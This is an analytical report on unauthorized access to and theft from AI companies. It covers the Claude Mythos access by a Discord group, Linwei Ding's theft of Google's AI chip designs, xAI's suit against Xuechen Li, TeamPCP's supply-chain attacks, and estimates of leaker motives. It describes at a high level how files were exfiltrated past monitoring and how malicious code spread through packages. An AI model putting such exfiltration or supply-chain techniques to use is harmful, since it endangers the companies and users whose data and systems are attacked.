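Anthropic's controls for keeping out unapproved users failed to stop this group, and they would have been no better at stopping someone with the same access who wanted to attack a hospital. The Next Web concluded that intent "is not a reliable safeguard" for a tool this capable, and Schappert warned that the next people to get in the same way might be criminals.

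Even well-meaning intruders add to the risk. Each member could have shared the access with a friend or had an account stolen. Glasswing's partners were mostly large organisations with security staff to prevent this, which a few hobbyists on Discord presumably did not have. The members could also have changed their minds, since people curious about a model famous for hacking may well want to see it hack. Tech Brew added that other groups might also have gained access without telling a journalist.

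Secrecy also made this leak last longer. OpenAI cut off the public Sora page after about three hours, but the Discord group had Mythos for at least 14 days. A public leak lets many people use a model, but the company finds out almost at once, whereas the few people in a private leak can continue for as long as they are careful. A public leak is probably worse for a video generator, because the harm grows with the number of users, but a private leak to the wrong person could do more damage if the model can help a single attacker break into important systems.

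Anthropic may have records of the members' requests, which would allow it to check their story about simple websites, but it does not seem to have said publicly what the records show. The company's later reporting mildly supports the story. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described malicious operations that Anthropic had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None involved a model of Mythos's class, except perhaps one case of illicit distillation. However, the report covers only selected cases of misuse that Anthropic had detected.

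Daring Fireball, a technology blog, argued that the affair discredited Anthropic either way. If Mythos was as dangerous as the company claimed, letting hobbyists in was a colossal failure, and if the intrusion did not matter, the company had exaggerated the danger. The first point is fair, but the group's harmless use does not show that Anthropic exaggerated, because people who avoid security questions learn nothing about how dangerous the answers would be. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed are better evidence of what Mythos could do. They do not settle how dangerous it would be in the hands of attackers, and some people suspected hype. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", though he was selling a competing product.

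### Whether a leak was bound to happen

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that unauthorized access to Mythos "was bound to happen." He said thousands of people probably had access to the model across the 40 or so companies, and that every addition to this "elite group" made it more likely to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

Lindner's general point is convincing, but the leak does not seem to have come from the people he counted. The member who helped the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and apparently did not work for a Glasswing partner. A developer that restricts a model to approved customers also has to consider everyone who helps build and test it, including people employed by other firms. The Next Web described the incident as a failure of the supplier's security as much as of Anthropic's.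 California's cybersecurity centre warned that suppliers' portals are part of the risk when a company shares a powerful model with outside partners.

Lindner concluded that companies should limit more strictly who can reach their most important systems. Applying this to Glasswing's partners has a drawback, because any organisation that Anthropic leaves out cannot use Mythos to repair its software, and critics were already complaining about CISA's absence. Tighter limits on contractors would have done much less harm, because contractors need only the models they are working on.

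Lindner also concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" could get access to Mythos, China already had it. Daring Fireball asked whether the intelligence agencies of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had it too. The Discord group got in largely because one of its members already worked for a contractor. A foreign agency, though it has more money and skill, would have needed to recruit such a person or steal their credentials. Intelligence agencies do both, so Lindner may be right, but the group's success is not evidence that they had done so with Mythos. Anthropic's assurance that it had no other concerns about access is weak evidence that they hadn't, since it covers only what the company had found by late April, and the company had apparently overlooked the Discord group for two weeks.

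## Insiders who steal for money, and how they differ

The contractor who helped the Discord group reach Claude Mythos apparently made no money from it. A mercenary insider, by contrast, is an employee or contractor who takes secrets for money, a job or a rival business. The best-documented example in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, because prosecutors had to prove their account of him to a jury.

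### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres, where thousands of chips act together as a supercomputer to train AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied more than 1,000 confidential files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes the chips work together, and a custom network card. They contained know-how rather than model weights, so they were useful mainly to somebody who wanted to build a similar computing centre.

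Less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding began copying before these emails, so either the talks had started sooner or he was collecting material before he knew how he would use it. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November he gave 7% of it to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, which runs a programme for start-ups, in return for capital. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

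Google caught Ding through a later, smaller upload, which he made from China to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files. Google found the earlier files on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China, and the colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

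A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. After an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

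On 20 August, less than seven months after that verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of it. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he let the seven theft convictions stand but found insufficient evidence of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets. In his view, the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

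On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

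On 19 October the American government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, which might have profited from the theft. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets as well as those who commit one.

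### Xuechen Li and xAI

The case against Xuechen Li consists so far of accusations by his former employer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in California on 28 August 2025, accuses him of misappropriating trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement, fraud, and violating a state law on access to computer data. Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all parts of its technology. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that he allegedly uploaded confidential data to his own storage on 25 July, three days before resigning. xAI asked the court to stop him from working at OpenAI while the case continued.

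Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares three days before he quit, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also says he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. If xAI has described the document accurately, it is strong evidence that he took the files, but no court appears to have ruled on his conduct. The share sale is weaker evidence, because an employee leaving for a rival has ordinary reasons to sell.

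xAI also sued OpenAI, with less success. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI, only that eight of its employees had left for the company at around the same time. xAI tried again in March. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Lin rejected the new version too, finding that questions about Li's past projects and where he would fit best were "routine" parts of hiring. She thought that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. So even if xAI proves that Li took its secrets in order to change jobs, that would not prove that the new employer wanted them.

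### Thefts by outsiders

Some of the largest recent thefts from AI companies involved no known insider. TeamPCP, a criminal group that appeared in late 2025, attacks widely used free software. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a cycle in which the group gets into a network where developers are building a popular tool and hides malicious code in the tool. When other developers install it, the code steals their credentials, and the group uses these to tamper with the tools those developers are building.

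In March 2026 the group did this to LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to AI services. Developers download it millions of times a day, and the malicious code stayed in it for only a few hours. The attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, and it published samples. Mercor confirmed the LiteLLM attack but would not discuss the gang's claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

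TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that the attack and Meta's decision to pause its work with Mercor were confirmed, but the size of the theft was not. The AI companies worried more that the thieves might have learned how the companies train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) said this would expose the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The thieves wanted money, but their theft also helped the Discord group, which was merely curious and used information from Mercor to reach Mythos.

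In May, malicious code that TeamPCP had put into TanStack, a collection of free tools for building user interfaces, reached a Mistral developer's computer. For a few hours on 11 and 12 May, tampered versions of Mistral's own software packages were publicly available. TeamPCP then advertised about five gigabytes from 450 of Mistral's repositories, which it described as code for training, testing and running models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group asked for no more than $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer, and invited Mistral to buy. It threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week.

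Mistral described a more limited breach. It told reporters that the criminals got into a code management system, but not its core repositories or research environments. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) reported one affected developer's device and no impact on its infrastructure, and did not mention stolen repositories. The group had a reason to exaggerate what it was selling, and Mistral had a reason to play it down. It is unclear whether anyone bought the files.

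TeamPCP was selling source code from about 4,000 of GitHub's internal repositories instead of demanding a ransom. A member who calls himself "T" explained why in an interview with the security researcher Erez Yalon, available in machine translation as *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*: "We are not extortionists, we are here for money, and as quickly as possible." The group had asked for $50,000 and claimed to have been offered $95,000.

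T had other motives too. He was angry at the governments of Iran and Israel, and said this made Israeli security tools a prime target. He said he had looked for legal work testing companies' defences, but turned to crime because a prospective employer did "something very unethical". This is only his own account, and he had reason to blame someone else for his crimes. But it suggests that people don't always fit one category, since he cited a cause and a grievance while selling to the highest bidder.

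Australian police charged two men on 26 August with a combined 14 offences over the TeamPCP supply-chain attacks. The group allegedly paid them in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software* (Otto, 2026).

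A thief could also sell access to a model instead of files, either with an insider's help or by using stolen keys or accounts opened under false names. Attackers would presumably have paid for the access that the Mythos group had, but its members apparently did not try to sell it.

### What money changes

Ding took technical documents and, by xAI's account, Li took confidential data about its technology. TeamPCP offered source code. People who have leaked on principle mostly shared something that strangers could use immediately, such as Presser's copy of LLaMA or the Sora page. The difference comes from the intended audience. A start-up with engineers and chips can save years by studying Google's designs, while a hobbyist would rather have a working chatbot. A frontier model's weights would still be well worth stealing for money, so their absence from these cases may only mean that companies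 guard them better or that nobody has caught such a thief.

Secrecy more reliably separates people who steal for money from people who leak on principle. Ding's documents were valuable to Zhisuan only while its competitors lacked them, and he hid his business from Google for as long as he could. TeamPCP's promise to sell to a single buyer had the same purpose. Someone who leaks on principle has to publish for the public to benefit. However, TeamPCP threatened to publish Mistral's files if they did not sell, which shows that a free release can begin as a failed sale. If the files had later appeared on a forum without the advertisement, many readers might have thought an idealist leaked them.

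Theft for money and public leaks differ in who benefits, but the beneficiaries can overlap. Ding, his colleagues and his investors stood to gain from his theft. A public leak benefits everyone who can use the files, including companies and governments that would otherwise have paid a thief for them. These are the buyers that security staff worry about, and a leak still gives them the model, though without an exclusive advantage.

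Contact with a buyer or employer is probably the best evidence of a commercial motive. Ding had a job offer, an agreement with an investor and a talk to give, which all left records. No such contact is publicly documented in the leaks of NovelAI's model, LLaMA or Miqu, but nobody has publicly identified the people who first released those, so as far as is known, investigators have had no suspect's emails to search.

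Planning shows that a person acted deliberately, but it is a poor guide to why. Ding copied files for almost a year and arranged for a colleague to scan his badge, yet Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Sora protesters wrote a letter, prepared a working web page and collected signatures. Presser, who had much the same belief in access as other defenders of leaks, copied LLaMA during a party.

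Companies learn about thefts for money much more slowly, because nobody announces them.

| Case | How the company learned of it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's main theft | its own search of his records, after hearing of his talk to investors | 19 months from the first upload |
| Claude Mythos | apparently from journalists | about two weeks of use |
| Miqu | the model was on a public website | five days from upload to Mistral's statement |
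| Sora | the page was open to everyone | about three hours until OpenAI cut it off |

The Mythos group was secretive but not motivated by money. A company that judged its security only by the leaks it had heard about would overestimate the share caused by people who want publicity.

Leakers with good intentions may still be guilty of stealing trade secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that theft of trade secrets requires no link to a foreign state, and that the seven counts that survived against Ding each carry up to ten years. Under the American statute, prosecutors have to show that the thief meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The thief need not be the one who benefits, so a researcher who put a company's secret training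 methods online could meet that test without making any money, although a jury might be more sympathetic.

A company can also sue without waiting for a prosecutor, as xAI did. Three of its four claims against Li (breach of contract, misappropriation and improper access to data) could also apply to an employee who gave the same files away. People who leaked on principle seem to have fared better than Ding. Meta sent takedown notices but does not seem to have sued Presser, and OpenAI apparently left the Sora artists alone. But Presser was an outsider who copied files already in circulation, and the artists gave away three hours of access, so an employee who published a frontier model's weights shouldn't expect similar treatment.

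### Recruiters who pose as believers

Leakers may not know whom they are helping, as RAND warned in its 2024 report on securing model weights. An intelligence officer or a rival's agent can pretend to share an employee's beliefs, an old spy tactic called false-flag recruitment. If the employee thinks AI companies should be more transparent, the recruiter might claim to represent researchers who want to examine the model for dangers. The employee then hands over the file out of conviction, without knowing that it is going to a state or a competitor.

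A recruiter who poses as an ally might get a file for free from an employee who would refuse a large sum from a foreign government. This leaves no payment for investigators to trace. The employee is also less likely to report the approach, because it looks like a conversation between people who agree, and may even keep it secret to protect the supposed ally.

This makes it harder to use a leaker's own statement as evidence. An employee deceived in this way could explain the leak sincerely, lose a job over it and still be wrong about who was behind it. The statement would establish why the employee leaked the file, but not who benefited. Investigators would need to look at how the employee met the people who received the file and what those people did with it.

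An idealist who is asked to hand over a model privately has reason to suspect a recruiter, because somebody who wants everyone to have the model has little need to receive it first. A journalist may also ask for a private copy, though, to check it and protect the source. Recruiters may even accept a public release, since a government whose own laboratories are behind may be content for everyone to have the model if it gets a copy without exposing its agents.

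There is no public evidence of a false-flag recruiter in any of the AI leaks from GPT-2 to Mythos. That is only mildly reassuring, because several of the original leakers are anonymous and a successful deception would look like an ordinary leak. The risk is greater for employees with access to weights than for testers like the Sora artists, because a state could probably have obtained the testers' access in simpler ways.

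People can also claim to support a cause to raise money. Ding quoted Chinese government policies in a presentation for investors, and in his application to a Shanghai talent programme he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors took this as evidence that he meant to serve the state. Chhabria thought Ding wanted the government's money, which is more convincing because founders usually tell investors and grant committees what they want to hear.

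### Defences and the motives they affect

Giving fewer people access reduces the risk of leaks whatever the motive, but it does little about those who keep access. Google had already restricted the material Ding stole to employees whose work required it, and he was one of them. Li, one of xAI's first engineers, reportedly had access to all of its technology, which is a better argument for tighter limits because few people need everything at once. Limits also matter for suppliers' staff, as the Mythos leak showed. Tighter limits might have helped in some of these cases, but no company has published a comparison of leaks before and after tightening them.

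Monitoring for copying matters most against insiders who steal for money, because they usually need time to collect material and turn it into a business. Google logged transfers out of its network, and the logs eventually revealed Ding's uploads. But he had copied files into notes and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection, and nobody worked out what he had done until Google learned of his second job. Somebody has to examine the records early enough to act on them. Asking about outside businesses might have caught him sooner than better software would have.

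Monitoring is less useful against a person who copies a file and publishes it the same evening, because the file is already online by the time an analyst reads the alert. To stop that kind of leaker, the system has to block large transfers instead of recording them, or require a second person's approval, as RAND recommended for sensitive operations. Blocking suits weights better than documents because weight files are so large. It works whatever the motive, though an employee willing to photograph a screen can still take know-how.

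Watermarks that differ for each recipient mainly deter people who hope to stay anonymous. An early-access partner who wants to share a model may reconsider if a leaked copy can be traced to their company. Watermarks have less effect on somebody who intends to sign a statement, as many of the Sora protesters did, and hardly any on a thief who sells to a rival, because the owner may never see the copy. The best practical evidence is Mistral's leaked Miqu model, though Mistral never credited its watermark with finding the leaker. Research on tracing leaked copies is more encouraging, but it tests whether an owner can identify a copy, not whether the threat of being traced changes anyone's behaviour.

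Hosted access, in which partners use a model on the developer's servers instead of receiving the file, doesn't change anyone's motives but limits the damage a leak can do. It is the best-supported defence. OpenAI ended the Sora leak in about three hours, and Anthropic could revoke the Discord group's access to Mythos, but Meta never got LLaMA back. Hosted access is also worth less to a buyer, because the developer can cancel it. For a dangerous model, however, a few weeks of secret use may be enough to do serious harm. Hosted access also hinders researchers who need to alter a model's weights, and they may be among the people most likely to resent the restriction.

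Better terms for testers could address grievances like those of the Sora artists, who objected to unpaid work and to OpenAI's control over what they could publish. It is unknown whether better terms would have prevented their protest, and OpenAI does not seem to have tried them. Paying testers would not satisfy someone who thinks the model should belong to everyone. Fair pay does not reliably stop insiders from stealing for money either. If xAI's account is right, Li took its secrets around the time he received some $7 million for his shares. Ding was already a Google engineer when a start-up offered him a title and a stake.

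Employees who object to a company's conduct may be less likely to leak if they can take the objection to someone they believe will act on it. The closest thing to evidence is the case of Connor Leahy, who called off his release of a GPT-2 copy after people he respected answered his arguments. He was an outsider with a weak model, so the case shows only that a serious hearing can change the mind of someone who believes in openness. Neither Ding nor Li is known to have acted over a complaint that Google or xAI could have heard.

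A channel for dissent might also protect against false recruiters, since an employee who can raise a concern openly has less need of a sympathetic stranger. The channel would also have to reach outside the company, because some complaints are about the people in charge. American trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially discloses a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who posts the secret online, and an employee who objects only that a lawful model is not public has no violation to report.

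## How common the motive is

A count of publicly known cases probably overstates the share of leaks made on principle, because people who leak on principle usually want publicity and people who steal for money avoid it. The count is still the best starting point, because nobody seems to have surveyed AI leaks systematically.

### The known cases

Fifteen leaks and thefts since 2019 are documented well enough to compare. The evidence of a motive is strong if the person signed a statement at the time, a court heard the evidence, or the thief openly offered the material for sale. It is moderate if the statement was anonymous or pseudonymous, or if the only account comes from an accuser. "None" means that the person's beliefs can only be guessed.

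| Date | What got out | Who was responsible | Motive | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google's AI chip and software documents | employee | money | strong |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, weights | probably a partner | unknown | none |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image models, weights and code | unidentified intruder | unknown | none |
| March 2023 | LLaMA, weights | probably a partner | unknown | none |
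| March 2023 | LLaMA, Shawn Presser's copy | outsider | belief in openness, impatience, attention | strong |
| July 2023 | SDXL 0.9, weights | probably a partner | unknown | none |
| January 2024 | Miqu, weights | employee of a partner | unknown | none |
| 2024 | Miqu, wolfram's merges | outsider | belief in openness | moderate |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, weights (alleged) | unknown, possibly an accident | unknown | none |
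| November 2024 | Sora, access | partners | grievance, some belief in openness | strong |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, code | accident | does not apply | does not apply |
| July 2025 | xAI's confidential data (alleged) | employee | money or a new job | moderate |
| March 2026 | Claude Code, code | accident | does not apply | does not apply |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos, access | a contractor and others | curiosity | moderate |
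| May 2026 | Mistral's code | outside criminals | money | strong |

Some cases do not belong in the count. Connor Leahy never published his full-size copy of GPT-2, which was his own work. Runway claimed a right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the company that had complained dropped its complaint. Claw Code may be an independent program. The early web pages for OpenAI's gpt-oss models may not have given anyone a working model. The thieves who robbed Mercor took a supplier's data. Different criteria would give a slightly different total.

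Three of the 15 cases involve a stated belief in openness. Two of these are the cases of Presser and wolfram, who spread files that somebody else had already leaked. The third, the Sora protest, is the only case in which the people behind the original leak said anything in favour of openness, and openness was not their main concern.

That leaves 13 first releases and thefts. Two were accidents, three were apparently for money, one was out of curiosity, one was the Sora protest, and six, all involving weights, have no known motive. No one has established the motive for any first leak of a model's weights, although these are the leaks people most often attribute to idealism.

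Eleven of the 13 cases were deliberate, if the Llama 3.1 leak was. The share of these that involved a belief in openness depends heavily on the six cases in which the leaker is unidentified. If none of those leakers was an idealist, the share is one in 11 (9%), and if all of them were, it is seven in 11 (64%). The upper figure is unlikely, because Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Llama 3.1 all leaked shortly before their developers published them, when an idealist had little to gain by leaking them. A more reasonable upper limit counts only the leaks of NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu as possibly idealistic. With Sora, this makes four in 11 (36%).

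### Ideology in ordinary data breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers far more cases. Almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, contributed records of incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, where an unauthorised person had definitely obtained data. Verizon classifies motives with the VERIS vocabulary, which allows several motives for one breach, and excludes breaches with an unknown motive from the percentages.

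Money was a motive in 88% of breaches and espionage in 13%, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. These figures add up to 101%, so ideology must be rare or overlap with the other two motives.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) breaks down the motives for breaches by industry. Ideology accounts for 2% of breaches in each of education, public administration and information, the category closest to a software company. It accounts for 1% in each of agriculture, entertainment, mining and transport. Verizon lists none for the other industries, including professional services, where it studied 2,558 breaches. Multiplying each percentage by the number of breaches in that industry gives about 110 ideological breaches out of 19,377, or 0.6%. The estimate is rough because Verizon rounds its percentages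 and does not know the motive for every breach.

The figure is also low partly because ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, made up 48% of all breaches. No AI leak in the table involved ransomware. If no ransomware attack was ideological, excluding these attacks would roughly double the share, to a little over 1%.

Verizon's data also suggest that ideology is mainly an outsider's motive. Ideology was a motive in 3% of basic web application attacks, which all came from outside the victim organisation and mostly relied on stolen passwords or unrepaired flaws. Verizon also counted 766 breaches by people who abused their legitimate access, and did not list ideology among the motives. The leading motive was convenience, at 60%, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work at home. Money followed at 33%, espionage and grudges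 at 4% each, and fun at 2%.

But percentages for insiders change a lot from year to year. Verizon's *Privilege Misuse*, from the 2024 edition, gave ideology as a motive in 2% of 854 breaches and money in 88%. Employees probably did not become so much less interested in money within two years. Verizon attributes part of the decline in insider cases to changes in who contributes data and how well they detect malicious insiders, and the same changes could easily affect the percentages for motives. An earlier Verizon study of insiders, reported in Digital Guardian's *New Insider Threat Report Breaks Down Scenarios, Statistics*, found money at 47.8%, fun at 23.4% and espionage at 14.4%, with ideology among four less common motives.

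Even if Verizon had recorded a breach by an idealistic AI researcher, it would be hard to find in these totals. Ideology is consistently near the bottom of Verizon's list of motives, whichever organizations contribute data. But the data don't measure how common this motive is among people who work with AI models, some of whom have strong views on whether those models should be public.

Volunteers for the VERIS Community Database (VCDB) find publicly reported incidents and classify them from public information, using the same vocabulary as Verizon. Anyone can therefore check a motive code against the articles behind it, which is impossible with Verizon's anonymous records. But the database misses thefts that companies do not disclose, so it has the same bias as the table of AI leaks.

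*Actor Variables* also requires coders to treat someone who has already resigned as an outsider, but someone who copies files just before resigning as an insider. The motive for an accident is coded "Not Applicable", not "Unknown". This distinction matters for AI leaks because calling the Claude Code accident unexplained would suggest that someone might have leaked the code for idealistic reasons, which probably didn't happen.

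### Court cases and espionage

Court records give fuller accounts of motives but cover an unusual group of people. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) describes about 1,100 American insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse. It leaves out cases that were dismissed or settled, and most of the rest went through federal criminal courts. Only 51 insiders (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those committed sabotage, so most damaged systems rather than publishing anything. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 insiders (14%).

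Presser and the Sora artists could not have appeared in this collection because nobody prosecuted them. Samples taken from criminal cases therefore tend to undercount leaks motivated by principle.

The longest-running studies of motive concern espionage. The US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, PERSEREC, has kept a database of American spies for three decades. The fourth of its reports, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Its categories of motive include money, disgruntlement, ingratiation, coercion, thrills, recognition and "divided loyalties". The last, which means putting another country or cause before the United States, is the closest to ideology.

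How common it looks depends on how one counts. Herbig's coders recorded every motive they found for each person and chose a main one. Of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later:

| Way of counting | Divided loyalties | Money |
|---|---|---|
| The only motive | 9 people (13%) | 7 people (10%) |
| The only or main motive | 24 people (36%) | 25 people (37%) |
| One of the motives | 30 people (45%) | 37 people (55%) |

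A newspaper could accurately report that either 13% or 45% of recent spies had divided loyalties, depending on how it counted motives. Figures for AI leaks would vary for the same reason. Presser counts as a believer in openness if any statement of belief is enough, but perhaps not if belief has to be the main motive, because he admitted to having other motives.

Herbig admits that ranking one person's motives is subjective, especially when the only sources are newspapers and court papers. She too prefers evidence from the time of the crime, though for some spies only a later explanation exists.

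Money has become less dominant in Herbig's cases since the 1980s, when it was the only or main motive for 63% of those who began. Divided loyalties rose from 18% to 36% over the same period, partly because the later cases include more kinds of offence, such as leaks and illegal exports. By contrast, Taylor and Snow (2010) had found that money and disgruntlement were growing in importance among Americans who betrayed their country, while ideology was waning. The two studies define their groups differently, so they do not establish a trend that would apply to AI companies.

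Herbig found that 94 people across all three periods received no money. About half were unpaid because the authorities intercepted them before they could deliver anything, and only 24 acted out of ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. Inferring an ideological motive from the lack of payment alone would therefore have been wrong about three times in four. Inferring idealism from a free upload may be the same mistake, though a model posted on a public website, unlike many of these cases, is not an interrupted sale.

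Some of the 209 passed information to the public or the press instead of a foreign state, and they are the closest match for people who leak AI models. Herbig counts seven prosecuted leakers, all arrested between 2005 and 2013. She leaves out Edward Snowden because no court has tried him. Five gave information to journalists or websites, one to lobbyists and one to a legal rights group.

Even these leakers were not all idealists. Shamai Leibowitz, a translator working for the FBI, gave a blogger transcripts of conversations at the Israeli embassy. He told the judge he had believed it was in the public interest, and the blogger, a friend, said he was trying to prevent an attack on Iran. Stephen Kim, who analysed North Korea's nuclear programme, told the FBI that a reporter had exploited his vanity, and later signed a statement that he was not a whistleblower. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer,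 had given an interview about waterboarding and become a favourite source for reporters. Herbig thought he enjoyed the attention. All three released secrets that could inform the public, but that alone does not show they did it for the public's sake.

Espionage cases are still a poor basis for estimating what share of AI leakers believe in openness. Spies with divided loyalties usually want to give a secret to one country and keep it from everyone else. The penalties for espionage are also much heavier, which must deter many people who would leak an AI model for fun.

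### Why known cases mislead

Suppose there are 100 unauthorised releases and thefts. Ten are leaks on principle, and the public hears about all of them because the leakers publish the files. The other 90 are secret thefts, and the public hears about nine. Leaks on principle then make up 10 of the 19 known cases, or 53%, but only 10% of all cases.

The correction works in the other direction as well. If someone knows how often each kind of case becomes public, they can divide the known cases by that rate:

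true share = (a ÷ d₁) ÷ (a ÷ d₁ + b ÷ d₂)

Here a is the number of known leaks on principle, b is the number of known thefts for money, and d₁ and d₂ are the fractions of each kind that become known. In the example, a is 10, b is 9, d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0.1, which gives 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%.

Nobody knows d₂ for AI companies, so the percentages below show what different values would imply. The table of AI cases lists three apparent thefts for money: Linwei Ding's, the one xAI alleges, and the theft of Mistral's code. It lists one first leak on principle if only Sora counts, or four if NovelAI's intruder and the first leakers of LLaMA and Miqu also acted on principle. The percentages compare these leaks with the thefts for money, leaving out cases of accident or curiosity and the other unexplained cases, and assume that every leak on principle becomes known.

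| Thefts that become known | Share on principle, if one known leak was | Share on principle, if four known leaks were |
|---|---|---|
| all | 25% | 57% |
| half | 14% | 40% |
| one in ten | 3% | 12% |

These numbers are small, so one more confirmed idealist or thief would change them noticeably. The share of cases that are discovered matters about as much as the unknown motives, and there is reason to think it is well below half. Google took 19 months to find Ding's main theft, and might never have looked if it had not heard about his other company.

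Verizon faces the same difficulty with its much larger sample. In an appendix, Tony Martin-Vegue, a specialist in measuring security risk, points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and a good enough record of it reached a contributor. Thefts by insiders often go unnoticed because the thief uses access that the employer gave them for their work. Verizon found that a simple review of departing employees' activity uncovered numerous breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

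Some leaks on principle must also go unnoticed. A researcher might quietly give a model to an academic friend, without releasing it publicly, because they believe knowledge should be shared. An employee who gives a file to a recruiter pretending to share their beliefs might never be discovered. If such cases are common, the true share is higher than the calculation implies.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

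A motive can be rare and still be likely to produce a leak if enough people have access. Suppose that each person with access has a chance p of leaking in a given year, and that people decide independently. The chance that one person does not leak is 1 − p. The chance that none of n people leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 2,000 people has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. It is not 100% because, although one person leaks per year on average, two or three do in some years and nobody does in others. The 1 in 2,000 figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one for AI companies.

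| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year, if p is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

If one leaker in ten acted on principle, each person's yearly chance of leaking on principle would be 1 in 20,000. A company that gave 2,000 people access would have a nearly 10% chance of such a leak each year. So a company could reasonably worry about leaks on principle even if it thought most leakers wanted money.

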